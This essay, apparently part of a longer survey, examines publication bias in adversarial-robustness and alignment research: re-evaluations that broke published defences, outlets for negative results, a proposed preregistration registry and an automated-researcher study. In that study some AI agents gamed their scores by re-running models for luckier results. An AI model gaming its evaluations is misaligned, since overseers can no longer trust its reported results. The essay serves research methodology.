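A model is robust if it keeps behaving correctly on adversarial examples, which are inputs chosen to make it fail. For instance, an image classifier may label a photograph correctly but mislabel a copy with changes a person would hardly notice. A defence is a method meant to prevent such failures.

A robustness claim needs a threat model, a statement of the adversary's assumed goals, knowledge and abilities. Many studies of image classifiers assume that the adversary knows everything about the model but can change each pixel only slightly. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) points out that without a threat model, a claim is often either impossible to falsify or trivially false.

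Researchers usually report robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier would label correctly under every permitted change. Ordinary testing is a poor way to measure it. If a system fails once in a billion random inputs, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing the problem, but an adversary may find it by searching. Researchers therefore search for changes that cause errors and count the images for which they find none:

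measured robustness = true robustness + (1 − true robustness) × share of failures the test misses.

If a classifier is truly robust on 10% of images, a test that misses half of the failures gives it a score of 55%, and one that misses 5% gives it 14.5%. As long as testers stay within the threat model, a weak test can make a defence look better than it is, but not worse.

### Why authors are badly placed to test their own defences

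In the blog post *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, Carlini (2020) explained that someone who has spent six months building a defence has no incentive to try seriously to break it, because success would leave nothing to publish. He did not think that authors set out to test badly, but good tests take time, nobody requires them, and the best possible outcome is a negative result.

This filter can fill a literature with defences that don't work, even if many researchers are careful. Suppose 100 teams each build a defence, and ten of the defences work. Half of the teams test thoroughly and publish only if their defence survives, while the other half use a weak test that every defence passes. If each half has five working defences, the careful teams publish five papers and the others publish 50, including 45 on defences that don't work. About 82% of the published defences therefore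 don't work, and the 45 failures that the careful teams found go unpublished.

Researchers can try to break their own defence and still overestimate its robustness. Carlini and three co-authors re-tested 13 defences in 2020. For ten of them, the original researchers had already run tests designed to break that specific defence, but those tests were too weak. Carlini and colleagues had warned a year earlier that a test that fails to break a defence may mean that the defence works or that the tester applied the test wrongly, and that such mistakes are hard to catch.

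Reviewers catch only some of these errors. According to Carlini, each of the three main machine learning conferences had recently received between 50 and 100 papers on defences, too many for the available specialists. If 75 of the defences submitted to a conference did not work, and each of a paper's three reviewers had a 60% chance of noticing, about five would get past all three. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) describes the second defence in two years that a leading security conference had accepted despite clear signs of a flawed evaluation. It also suggests that reviewers are more tempted to accept a claim of near-perfect robustness than a marginal improvement.

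### The record for image classifiers

Researchers re-tested many published defences between 2018 and 2020. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) covered defences from the ICLR 2018 conference that claimed, without mathematical proof, to withstand an adversary with full knowledge of the model. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) covered 13 newer ones. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced a standard set of tests, and *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) used it as the basis for a public leaderboard.

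| Re-evaluation | Tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Athalye, Carlini and Wagner | 9 defences | 7 relied on an effect that defeated standard tests without making the model robust |
| Tramèr and colleagues | 13 defences | None kept its claimed robustness |
| Croce and Hein | More than 50 models | All but one scored below the published claim, often by more than 10 points |
| Croce and colleagues | More than 120 evaluations | Several published claims were "highly overestimated" |

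The 2018 result is the best guide to how often such defences failed, because the researchers tested a whole group. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), six of the seven defences fell to a robust accuracy of 9% or less, and the seventh to 55%. Four of the six low scores are for defences tested alone, although their developers had proposed combining them with adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs designed to make it fail. Adversarial training was itself one of the nine defences. It later withstood many thorough tests, and when Croce and colleagues described their leaderboard, its best entries were still variants of adversarial training.

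In the 2020 study, Tramèr and colleagues evaluated defences that looked interesting to them. They did not choose which evaluations to present based on the outcomes, so the 13 failures were not picked from a longer list of results. Even if they had chosen the 13 defences at random, the result would be compatible with up to about 21% of all defences being sound. They also cautioned that some of the underlying techniques might still improve robustness.

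Croce and Hein's count needs similar caution, since almost any additional search will find a few more failures, and a slightly lower score does not refute a defence. The top three entries on RobustBench were measured carefully enough that their reported scores are 0.01 to 0.06 points below the benchmark's. The falls of more than 10 points are the real evidence of overclaiming. In the most striking case on the leaderboard, a defence with a claimed robust accuracy of 52.4% scored 18.5% on the standard tests and 7.4% after a further test.

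Croce and colleagues excluded three kinds of defence that are hard to test in a standard way, and acknowledged that this could bias their leaderboard. Many of the excluded defences would probably have done badly, so defences overall may be less robust than the leaderboard suggests, though any sound defences of those kinds are left out too.

These counts are for image classifiers from several years ago, but Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that the original evaluations of some language model defences also overestimated robustness.

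### Why these errors came to light

Refutations of robustness claims are easy to publish partly because they are easy to verify. Anyone can run the model on an input that makes it fail, so nobody can blame the failure on bad settings, as reviewers may when a new method fails to beat its baseline. Interpretability claims have no equally simple counterexample. The Google DeepMind team needed a task with a clear score before it could show that sparse autoencoders fell short.

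Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, sorted the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security into 644 on attacks and 518 on defences, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. The ratio was 2.1 to 1 for papers from security conferences and journals, while NeurIPS and ICML published more on defences. The overall ratio depends heavily on which reviews Zhang chose. It was about 1.4 before Zhang removed duplicates of papers cited by several reviews. Leaving out one review focused on attacks would lower it to 1.1, and leaving out one focused on provable defences would raise it to 1.9.

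Even where refutations are welcome, few researchers produce them. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that one paper re-evaluated earlier defences for every ten that proposed new ones. The work can be slow. The 2018 team spent five times longer rebuilding the defences than testing them. The work also depended on a small group, and Carlini took part in both the 2018 and 2020 re-evaluations.

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, noted that researchers had broken more than 50 defences published at leading machine learning conferences. They doubted that researchers would do the same for language model defences, because testing large models takes far more computing power and labour, and many outsiders will lack the resources or the incentive. If they are right, mistaken claims about language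 models may go uncorrected for longer than those about image classifiers did.

### Attempts that fail to break a defence

A researcher who tries to break a defence and fails has a null result, and a reader cannot easily tell whether the defence is sound or the attempt was too weak. Failed attempts are probably less likely to be written up than successful ones, which would make defences as a group look weaker than they are. This is an inference, since none of these researchers counted failed attempts or argued directly that they go unreported.

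Zhang argues that an attack paper can succeed by making one version of one model fail under favourable conditions, while reviewers expect a defence to hold across many models and against adversaries who adapt to it. Companies also have little reason to publish the protections they use, so some working defences may never enter the literature.

Croce and colleagues invite outsiders to test the models on the RobustBench leaderboard, but they add an outside result only if it lowers the model's score. The leaderboard therefore omits tests that find no new failures, however long they took. Two well-known defences are a partial exception, because researchers who invent a new test usually try it on them and publish the score even if it barely changes. On one of them, the best and second-best tests differed by only 0.03 points.

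Unlike the unpublished studies of the memory drill, unpublished failures to break a defence don't weaken a published refutation of it, because a defence is broken even if only one of twenty teams succeeds in breaking it.

Leaving unsuccessful attacks unpublished distorts the apparent failure rate of defences. Suppose researchers try to break 50 defences, of which 35 are unsound. They break 28 and publish all 28 refutations, but write up only two of the 22 unsuccessful attempts. Readers will see 28 of 30 defences refuted, or 93%, although only 70% of the original 50 are unsound.

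Too much pessimism could lead researchers to abandon good ideas. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), which refutes a defence, reports that two successful forms of adversarial training grew out of ideas that earlier researchers had tried and wrongly dismissed. Those cases show that the field can be too pessimistic, but they don't show that unreported attempts were the reason.

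### What reporting would settle the question

To judge whether a defence is sound, readers need to know how many serious attempts to break it have failed. Suppose an untested defence has a 50% chance of being sound, and a serious attempt breaks an unsound one 70% of the time. The chance that a defence is sound rises to 77% after it survives one attempt, and to 97% after it survives three independent ones. At present, a reader who finds no refutation often can't tell whether a defence has survived several attempts or was never tested.

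Reporting only the number of tests is not enough, because three nearly identical tests are likely to miss the same failures. Carlini and colleagues recommended reporting each test's settings and counting an image as robust only if it survives every test. They also recommended releasing the code and trained model so that others can repeat the tests.

Researchers can check how strong a test is by planting failures in a model and seeing whether the test finds them. If it misses them, its failure to find others is weak evidence that the defence works. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) introduced this check, which would have flagged the original evaluations of 11 of 13 published defences. Outsiders who fail to break a defence could use the same check to show that their null result is informative.

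The record also has to include the threat model. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) examined a defence meant to stop others from training a copy of a model on its answers. Even under a single threat model, the verdict depended on how fully the testers used the access it allowed. The paper recommends reporting results for defences under several threat models.

Reports should also state a defence's drawbacks and compare it with an undefended model. RobustBench lists no undefended models, according to *VanillaBench* (2026), so its users cannot see how much ordinary accuracy a defence loses. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) found that most evaluations omit how often a defence blocks legitimate behaviour. A defence that stops 95% of attacks is impractical if it also flags 40% of legitimate actions.

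Testing the undefended model also shows how much of the measured protection comes from the defence. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) examines this problem for guardrails, the filters that developers place around a language model. If the model alone would refuse 90 of 100 harmful requests, and the model and guardrail together refuse 95, the guardrail has added five refusals.

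## Where failed alignment experiments are recorded

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, can report failed experiments at machine learning conferences and workshops, on preprint servers, on company blogs and on internet forums. Such failures include an attack that does not break a defence, or a new training method that does not make a model more honest. The outlets where failures are easiest to report usually do the least to check the reports or help others find them.

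| Outlet | What a team must do to report a failure | Who checks it | How others find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main conferences | Write a full paper and wait three months or more | Assigned reviewers | Permanent, citable proceedings |
| Workshops | Write a paper and usually pay to attend | Reviewers, with a lower bar | Often no formal publication |
| Preprint servers | Write a paper | Nobody before it appears | Searches of titles and abstracts, or social media |
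| Company blogs | Get the company's approval | Colleagues, lawyers and communications staff | The company's website |
| Forums | Write a post | Any reader who chooses to comment | Searches of the forum |

The head of one safety non-profit told Transformer, for its article *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, that even the fastest conferences take about three months, a long time in AI. A team with a failed method has little reason to wait that long. The Alignment Journal, a new publication for alignment research, says conference reviewers are rushed and weakly motivated, and that workshops filter poorly for quality and do little for a researcher's career. The journal competes with these outlets, so it has an interest in pointing out their faults.

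Much alignment work appears on the forum LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. Pablo (2022), in an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, quotes the Alignment Forum's founders as saying that they might once have built a conference or journal, but expected a forum to provide faster and more comprehensive peer review. Popular posts can get that kind of review, as when specialists argued in detail over the negative results on sparse autoencoders that the DeepMind team posted. But the Alignment Journal's editors say that all but the most popular work often lacks deep expert review.

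Companies filter the results on their blogs differently. A former OpenAI employee described to Transformer an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers for unflattering implications. He said researchers avoided projects they did not expect to get cleared, much as the TESS researchers gave up on null results they expected journals to reject. But companies may prefer null results on some questions, because a positive result, such as finding that a model deceives its users, could embarrass them. Safety researchers may have the opposite bias. Transformer quotes a paper warning that people who worry about rogue AI may be prone to over-interpret evidence of it. Neither Transformer nor the paper it quotes counts how many results went unpublished.

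### Scher's proposal for a registry

In a forum post, *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, Aaron Scher suggested a venue that would deliberately accept negative and neutral results. It would be linked to a registry where researchers submitted their protocols before running experiments, and it would guarantee publication whatever they found, as registered reports do.

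Scher thought researchers could then avoid repeating each other's failures. He also expected that automated researchers could read thousands of small negative results that no person would have time for. But he listed more drawbacks than benefits.

His main concern was competence. He wrote that a failed project provides "close to no evidence" about a technique unless the reader believes that the team did the work well. Suppose an experiment on a useless technique appears to succeed 5% of the time. If a skilled team would succeed with a working technique 80% of the time, its failure is evidence of 4.75 to 1 against the technique. If an inexperienced team would succeed with a working technique only 15% of the time, its failure is evidence of about 1.1 to 1, and a reader who began with even odds should be only 53% sure that the technique doesn't work.

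The registry would therefore need reviewers, and Scher doubted that reviewing failed experiments was the best use of their time. The Alignment Journal considers about $3,000 per paper reasonable pay for reviewers, and its organisers budgeted about $850 per paper at a 2025 conference. At those rates, reviewing 100 failed experiments a year would cost between $85,000 and $300,000, not including any pay for writing them up.

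Writing up failures might also take more effort than it is worth, especially for a venue that other researchers do not respect. A precedent in plant science supports this concern. *Why science needs to publish negative results* (Granqvist, 2015) announced a journal for negative and unexpected results in the field, and the publisher had discontinued it by September 2016.

Scher's other objections concern secrecy. Some safety work is private and would never enter the registry. Some is hazardous, such as a method that could help someone misuse a model. Registering hazardous work would draw attention to it, but leaving it out might create an obvious gap that a novice could fill. Scher noted that the argument about gaps is too broad, because it also counts against any clear map of the field. He added that researchers should not be obliged to publish dangerous results, and that failing to publish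 after registering might reveal too much.

He concluded that the registry "doesn't seem like a very good idea" because it would take a lot of effort and probably fail. He preferred measures that would take less effort, such as small grants for writing up negative results and public support from senior researchers.

Most of these objections apply to guaranteed publication more than to registration. A short entry with a title, a date and a sentence about the plan would take minutes and need little review. Readers could still see from such entries how many teams had tried a technique, and each attempt that never led to a paper would count as some evidence against it. This would work only if researchers registered most of their projects and usually published their successes. Scher also doubted that enough researchers would take part.

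### The Alignment Journal

When the Alignment Journal announced its plans in 2026, a reader asked whether it would reduce publication bias by accepting papers based on their experimental setup rather than their results. Jess Riedel, one of its two managing editors, replied that the editorial board would decide but that this was probably a low priority. Riedel expected the journal's foundational and conceptual topics to be less vulnerable to publication bias than experimental psychology or economics, and compared the idea to preregistering papers in numerical mathematics. Riedel asked to hear more from anyone who thought alignment research had a serious problem with publication bias.

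The comparison with mathematics is partly right. Readers can check a proof, so a theorem is no less likely to be true because twenty other teams failed to prove it. But the journal also welcomes empirical studies of misalignment in frontier AI systems, where a significant result from one of twenty teams is weaker evidence if the other nineteen found nothing. If twenty teams look for deceptive behaviour and only the one that sees it publishes, readers will be misled as they were about the memory drill.

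Another reader suggested registered reports for expensive computational experiments. Riedel agreed that selective reporting was a problem, but said that solving it would mean requiring preregistration, and that authors would then take their papers to journals without the requirement. Riedel also considered compulsory preregistration too cumbersome for exploratory science. These are objections to requiring the format, but the readers had suggested offering it as an option, as many journals already do.

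Later in 2026, the Alignment Journal named its senior editors and advisers, began inviting selected papers, and said it planned to open submissions to everyone in October. It also published its scope, which includes the sentence "Negative results are in scope and we would like more of them." Its examples of negative results are impossibility theorems, counterexamples to claimed guarantees, refutations of published results, and failed attempts to formalise an idea when the author can explain why they failed.

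Many failed experiments would probably not qualify, because a submission must make a claim that would still matter without any particular model, dataset or benchmark. The editors will reject without review most interpretability findings that make no formal claim about what such findings can establish, and most results on attacks and defences that do not engage with theory. They might welcome a proof that a certain kind of probe can never detect deception, but would probably decline a report that one such probe had failed on one model. DeepMind's report on sparse autoencoders would be borderline, because it challenged a widely used method but tested it on one task.

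Accepted work must also be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now, and the editors direct papers that are correct but don't meet this standard to other outlets. This is close to Frankel and Kasy's rule that journals should publish the results that change decisions. Under this policy, ordinary failures stay on preprint servers and forums.

### Which failures are worth recording

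Lee divides failures into three types:

- **Type A, flawed method:** the researchers used the wrong test, collected too little data or failed to control for something important.
- **Type B, sound null:** a well-designed experiment did not find the effect.
- **Type C, ambiguous:** nobody can tell whether the idea or its execution was at fault.

Lee considers sound null results almost always informative, but thinks flawed experiments are worth publishing only when the mistake is common enough that a warning would help others. Lee opposes publishing every unsuccessful attempt, because a large number of careless reports could be worse than the current lack of reports. The classification is untested, and Lee acknowledges that people might not apply it consistently.

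Many failed alignment experiments would probably start as Type C, because a team that sees no improvement after trying a few settings cannot tell whether the method or the settings were at fault. Extra work can turn some of them into sound null results. For example, a team testing a defence can plant failures to check whether the test detects them.

A single experiment can also belong to two types, depending on the claim. DeepMind's comparison was a sound null on whether sparse autoencoders beat linear probes at detecting harmful requests. It was ambiguous on why they did worse, because the team could not tell whether better training would have helped.

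Authors have an interest in calling their own failed experiments sound, so someone else would have to check, which brings back Scher's problem of finding reviewers. A registry could record every attempt in a line or two and send only the null results that appear sound for review. Readers would learn little from the short entries about why a technique failed, but they could still count the attempts.

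### What automated researchers record

AI systems that do research can write up every attempt with almost no extra effort. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner published *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* on Anthropic's alignment blog. They used teams of five AI agents, built on the company's Claude Opus 4.8 model, to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in smaller models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong).

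Each agent reads earlier work, proposes a training method and describes it in a short paper without results. The system freezes this paper before training starts, much as a preregistration fixes a plan. The agent then trains the model for about 30 minutes and starts again with another idea. A separate program scores each trained model on several safety tests, and the system posts the score with the unchanged paper.

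Chen and colleagues disclose failed attempts. They report that the agents proposed 1,601 methods in total, and for each misbehaviour they plot every method's score and mark the methods they rejected for damaging the model's general abilities. Because they present most attempts in aggregate, readers can more easily see how many fell short than learn what each one was.

Knowing how many methods were tried helps readers judge the best scores. Chen and colleagues warn that each top score is biased upwards because it is the best of about 150. If all 150 methods were equally good, the highest score would be about 2.6 standard errors too high by chance. They checked for this bias with a test that the agents never saw, and the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on it for all ten misbehaviours.

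Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating. In 26 of those, the agent had re-run the same model in the hope of a better score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". A human researcher could do the same by trying different random seeds, usually without leaving a record.

#### A null result that needs care

Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly reduced general ability, but their tests were so small that a method could pass unless its score fell by roughly 11 to 13 points. They acknowledge that this check "rules out a collapse rather than certifying that capability is unchanged".

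Scores for following detailed instructions fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. No single drop was statistically significant, but if each score had been as likely to rise as to fall, all ten would have fallen only about once in 1,000 times. The true probability is somewhat higher because some runs started from the same model and so were not fully independent. Together, the ten null results are still good evidence of a loss, and readers can see it because Chen and colleagues reported them all.

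#### Does sharing failures help?

The agents in a team could read each other's results on a shared forum. The best method closed 23.3% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score in a sycophancy run with the forum, and 17.1% in one without it. Chen and colleagues call this difference suggestive because they ran each version only once. Agents also shared successes on the forum, so the comparison can't show how much sharing failures contributed.

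### Learning from a filtered literature

Agents may keep complete logs of their own work, but they still get many of their ideas from published papers. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, 98% of the methods in the sycophancy runs followed one well-known approach from 2023, and 95% of those in the power-seeking runs used one family of training techniques. The agents may have chosen these approaches because they work, or because papers on the alternatives were never published. On two problems, they switched techniques when another performed better. Removing the initial literature review lowered the score in one run from 29.4% to 20.7%, so even a literature filtered by publication bias seems to have been useful.

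Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, argues that AI scientists will amplify publication bias. An AI system that retrieved only the early papers on ego depletion, for example, could propose new treatments based on it without inventing anything. Chauhan measures the problem with a "null result gap":

gap = share of published hypotheses presented as successful − share of published hypotheses that are true or replicate.

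For psychology, Chauhan uses 92% for the first share and 36%, from a large replication project, for the second, a gap of 0.56.

Despite its name, this measure does not count missing null results, because both shares refer only to published hypotheses. Suppose researchers test 100 hypotheses with perfect accuracy, find that 50 are true, and publish only those. All 50 published hypotheses are presented as successful and are true, so the gap is zero even though 50 null results are missing. P-hacking would widen the gap even if every study were published.

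The inputs are also rough, partly because a failed replication does not prove that a hypothesis is false. Chauhan gives a gap of 0.60 for drug discovery and 0.35 for cancer biology, but the drug discovery figure relies heavily on a project that tried to reproduce cancer studies, so the difference may reflect the replication projects more than the fields.

#### The amplification index

Chauhan then supposes that an AI system adds bias when it retrieves papers, when it summarises them and when it evaluates ideas. The amplification index is the product of three numbers, 1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2, which is 2.18. Chauhan chose these numbers with related findings in mind, such as the gap in publication rates in the first TESS study, and describes them as first-order estimates. Nobody measured them in an AI research system.

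Chauhan also defines each multiplier as at least 1, so the index cannot show that a system reduces bias. A system that deliberately searched for failed replications would need a multiplier below 1.

Chauhan defines the index as the product of the multipliers, which is 2.18, but later uses the same symbol for that product times the gap in psychology, which is 1.22. Chauhan says the index is not a probability and can exceed 1. But the abstract says that a pipeline can amplify the distortion by a factor of 2.18, which is impossible for psychology on Chauhan's measure, the gap. The gap is a difference between two shares and cannot exceed 1, so psychology's gap of 0.56 can grow by a factor of at most about 1.8.

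Chauhan's more cautious claim is that systems without access to null results and retractions are more likely to amplify the bias than correct it. This is plausible but untested. Lee has proposed testing it directly by giving language models descriptions of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials, without the outcomes, and asking how likely each trial was to succeed. Researchers would then check whether the models were too optimistic, and whether giving them records of failed trials helped. Lee also cites a 2025 study in which adding failed chemical reactions to a model's training data improved its predictions. Chemists already have large collections of such failures, but alignment researchers would first have to record theirs.

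### How to measure publication bias in alignment

Nobody appears to have measured how often alignment research reports positive results. Researchers have published some negative results, and the incentives described above suggest that others go unpublished, but this evidence is not enough to calculate the rate.

A simple count would follow Fanelli's method. Two people would independently score a random sample of alignment papers and forum posts from one year without knowing where each had appeared. They would need separate categories for a safety method beating its baseline, a model misbehaving and someone breaking a defence, because each can count as a positive result and combining them could hide opposite biases. Like Sterling's count, this one could not show what had happened to the missing null results.

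Measuring how many failed alignment experiments go unpublished would take a list of projects made before the results existed. Funders and training programmes such as MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with mentors, are well placed to keep one. They could ask each researcher for a short plan at the start and for the result as soon as the project ended, which would avoid relying on memory, as Franco and colleagues sometimes had to. A year or two later, they could check whether the work had appeared as a forum post, a preprint or a reviewed paper.

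To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap in publication rates as large as the one in the first TESS study, the study would need about 22 projects with strong results and 22 with null results. For the smaller gap in the later TESS study, roughly 75% against 46%, it would need about 45 of each. If a fifth of projects produced null results, as in the first TESS study, a list of about 200 projects should be enough.

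Researchers who withheld a result because it was dangerous should be able to say so without describing it, so that investigators can count those projects separately. Companies would have to share their project lists, or the study would miss much of the field.
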